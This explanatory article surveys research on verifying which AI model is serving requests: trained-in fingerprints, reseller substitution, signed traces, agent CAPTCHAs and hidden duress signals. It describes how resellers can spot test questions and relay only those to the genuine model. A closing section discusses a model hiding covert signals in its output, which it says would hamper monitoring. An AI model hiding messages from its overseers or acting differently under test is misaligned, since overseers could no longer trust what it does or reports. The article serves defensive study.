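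The developer chose each answer at random from three options, so an unrelated model has at most a 1 in 3 chance of matching it. If she sends 50 prompts and requires 30 matches, an unrelated model will pass no more than about once in 10,000 tests.

Nasery and colleagues trained 24,576 pairs of secret prompts and answers into Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of ability. An earlier method that also used natural-looking prompts harmed the model noticeably after 256 pairs. They then trained fingerprinted models further on a standard set of instructions and responses. After this training, 77% of 1,024 pairs survived, as did more than 60% of 8,192 pairs. When they chose the secret answers at random, only 8.9% of 1,024 pairs survived.

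With 77% of the pairs intact, a retrained copy would still answer at least 30 of 50 correctly about 99.8% of the time. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most models with its newer kind of fingerprint kept it after further training on two datasets.

Developers want fingerprints to survive retraining so that they can recognize stolen models. This makes a fingerprint a poor test of a model's aims, because someone could retrain the model for a new purpose and leave most of the answers intact. If the engineer's model once answered all 50 prompts correctly and now answers 38, someone has probably changed the weights. She can't tell from the score whether the change improved the model's French or made it disloyal. If she has access to the weights file, she can detect any change by comparing its hash with the original's.

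### Used questions and pooled copies

A host who learns which prompts the developer sent can block them. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume that each pair of prompt and response is useless after one test. At 50 prompts a test, 24,576 pairs would last for about 490 tests. Nobody could memorize that many, so the developer has to store them in a file, which an AI system with access to her files could read.

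A used challenge-response pair reveals little about the others, unlike an answer computed from one memorized secret. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) describes an attacker who knows half the pairs and retrains the model to suppress them. The model's success on those pairs eventually fell to zero, but its success on the others didn't reliably drop.

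A developer can also give each customer's copy different pairs, so that it can trace a leaked copy to the customer. Customers could defeat this by pooling their copies and refusing to answer whenever the copies disagree. To counter this, Nasery and colleagues assign each pair to about a quarter of the copies at random. With 2,048 pairs in all, any three copies share about 30, which those three customers can't detect by comparing their copies. In simulated attacks by three customers, these shared pairs were enough to identify at least one of them almost every time.

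A host who controls the weights can do more than block used prompts. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten published schemes against such a host. Every check failed for eight of them, including the one discussed here, and 94% and 65% of checks failed for the other two.

Those attacks are a problem for a developer looking for stolen copies, because a thief wants the copy to fail the fingerprint test. A dishonest reseller wants the model being sold to pass, and has an easier way to achieve that.

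### Relaying the answer

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) checked 24 reseller endpoints by comparing their answers with those of known models, and 11 failed. Each endpoint is a connection to one advertised model, and a reseller can have several. A dishonest reseller could still pass a check that used a secret question instead.

1. The engineer sends her secret question to the reseller.
2. The reseller forwards it to the genuine model, which gives the secret answer.
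3. The reseller passes the answer back, and the engineer is satisfied.
4. She sends her ordinary work, and the reseller gives it to a cheaper model.

Asking a fresh question every time wouldn't help, because the reseller can send any message it guesses is a test to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could recognize known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) reports a simple classifier that recognized 98% of test questions of several common kinds and mistook 1% of real requests for tests.

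Asking the model its name is even less useful. In Tian's experiments, DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, and a suitable system prompt made every substitute claim to be the advertised model.

A reseller could also switch models partway through a conversation. Tian studied eight-turn conversations in which the genuine model answered the first four turns and a substitute answered the rest. Later turns cost more because each request includes the whole conversation so far, so the switch saved the reseller 52% to 61% of the bill. The substitute also imitated the style of the earlier answers. A classifier's detection rate fell from 97% to 72% when DeepSeek replaced Claude Sonnet, and from 87% to 54% when the cheaper Claude Haiku did.

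Tian's remedy, called LINEUP, uses ordinary turns from the engineer's own work instead of secret questions, so the reseller can't pick out the tested turns. For each one, she sends the same conversation to the official service four times, then scores those four replies and the reseller's by how closely they resemble the advertised model's style. If the reseller is honest, his reply has a 1 in 5 chance of coming last on one turn and a 1 in 625 chance of coming last on four. In practice, the test combines the ranks and doesn't require the reply to come last every time. On two commercial models, it caught 81% of substitutions after four turns and wrongly accused an honest reseller 5.6% of the time. The 16 extra requests cost about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet.

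In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a cheaper test. They send 250 requests in all, using five simple questions such as asking the model to choose a letter, number or color. Models differ in which answers they give most often, so the engineer can compare how often each answer appears with results from the official service. The test detected most substitutions among 16 models and cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced.

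This method tests behavior and can't identify the weights, so a harmless change in settings or a long conversation may look like a substitution. Tian found that Gemma, an open model from Google, usually picked 3 as its "random" digit in a new conversation but 7 in a long one. A reseller could also recognize such odd questions as tests, which would be harder if they resembled ordinary work.

### Signed answers and execution traces

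A signature can reveal substitutions that a secret question misses. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes that model providers sign their responses, because a relay can alter a genuine answer on its way to the user. A reseller can't produce the provider's signature for a cheaper model's answer. The signature should also cover the user's request and a fresh challenge, so that an old signed answer can't be reused.

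*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) instead puts the relay's program in protected hardware that can prove what it is running. The program passes on requests and answers unchanged. *AttestLLM* (2025) uses protected hardware to check models running on people's own devices, and is designed to catch a device that runs the genuine model only during checks.

Signed execution traces extend this idea to an agent that takes several steps. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) consider an agent whose host might replace its model or invent its output.

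1. A public identity document lists the agent's model and tools, and explains how to check each one.
2. When the agent calls a model over the internet, an independent notary helps to run the encrypted connection without being able to read it.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, which fixes its contents without revealing them.
4. The host reveals the relevant parts, and anyone can check them against the notary's signature and the identity document.

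The model provider doesn't have to change anything. For five commercial models, the first message took roughly 15% to 80% longer than an ordinary call. By the 32nd message, the delay grew to about two to eight times the ordinary time, because the notary had to process a longer conversation. Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent that could prove each decision in about six seconds, which is fast enough for occasional trades.

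A trace is good evidence of which service answered, but the engineer still has to trust the provider to run the model it names. The system also doesn't prove that an answer is new, so a host can reuse an old proof. The host can also choose which results to reveal. Suppose the agent recommends the trade he wants in 1 run out of 5. If he runs it ten times, he has an 89% chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and its proof would be genuine. The engineer could prevent this by requiring him to register each run in advance and publish every result.

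### Tests that any capable agent can pass

Some websites want to admit AI agents but keep out people posing as agents, as well as simple scripts that flood the site with junk. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a timed test for this purpose. In each of three rounds, the visitor reads a technical story averaging 682 tokens and has 15 seconds to answer a question about it. Later rounds depend on earlier ones, which the visitor has to remember.

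Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stayed within the 15-second time limit in 18 of 20 sessions, with a median time of 7.1 seconds a round. It didn't pass all 18, because some sessions ended early when it gave a wrong answer. The 20 sessions produced only 47 rounds, so at most 15 can have run to the end. Xu and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least 148 seconds to read the average story and type an answer, based on published reading and typing speeds rather than tests with people. A person who skimmed for the answer might be faster, though the limit leaves little time even for that.

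*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) focuses on telling language models from scripts. Its program fills a story template with random facts and calculates the answer to a question about them. Eight models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, while two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. But a visitor can use a model to pass the test and then a script for everything else. More frequent tests would limit this but would create more work for honest agents.

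Neither test would help the engineer recognize her own system, because a thief's copy or a rival's model would pass just as easily. Like a sentry's question about state capitals, these tests only identify the group a visitor belongs to.

### A duress signal inside the model

A funkspiel bank card keeps working after a break-in but secretly alerts the bank. A stolen model might similarly keep answering questions while hiding a distress signal in its text.

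In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed a hidden mark that could carry such a signal, although they designed it for honest audits. An auditor uses a secret key to choose a list of tokens for each model. A small add-on makes the model use those tokens slightly more often when it summarizes its reasoning, and the auditor counts them. Suppose the listed tokens normally make up a quarter of the text and the add-on raises this to a third. In a summary of 300 tokens, the auditor would expect 100 listed tokens instead of 75. If each token were independent, fewer than 1 in 1,000 unmarked summaries would contain 100 or more.

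Checking the mark verifies only the summary, so a provider could still use a cheaper model for the answer. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the provider can't extract the key, the token lists or the add-on's weights. That assumption fails if someone steals a model with the mark built in, because the thief then has the weights.

A stolen model also has no obvious way to detect the theft. A bank card can detect someone breaking into its chip, but copying a file of weights doesn't change the file. The owner could instead have her servers add a signed, dated note to every prompt, and have the model send the distress signal whenever the note was missing. But the model would have to check the signature by itself, which ordinary training on examples can't teach it to do securely.

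A stealthy signal would have to stay hidden from a thief who can inspect everything he has stolen. The funkspiel card achieves this by erasing its old secret, but a stolen model would still contain its normal behavior, its distress behavior and the rule for switching between them. If the thief had recorded one genuine prompt, he could run it with and without the note and compare the probability of every possible next token, and any difference would expose the signal. The date on the note wouldn't stop him, because the model's only source for the date is the text he gives it. Even without a recorded prompt, he might find the rule by comparing the weights with those of an earlier version, as researchers do to recover trained trigger phrases.

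*Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) lists the requirements for an ordinary fingerprint when a thief has the model's weights and suspects that they contain one. The fingerprint must look like natural text, never appear by accident, survive changes such as retraining and compression, and leave the model as useful as before. A distress signal must also reach the owner. The owner won't see it if the thief uses the model in private, and a thief who publishes the output can first have another model reword it, which could remove the signal.

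Hidden signals would also make a model harder for its legitimate owner to supervise. A company that monitors its agents for secret messages would have trained one of them to send such messages. Its staff would need the key to tell the approved signal from anything else hidden in the text, and someone who stole the key could use it to track where customers had published the model's output. The model would also falsely signal a theft whenever the owner's servers left out the note by mistake.

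The owner can avoid most of these drawbacks by putting the alarm in the servers, which can detect someone copying the weights and report it openly. If a copy gets out anyway, she can test suspect services for an ordinary fingerprint, which appears only when she checks for it.
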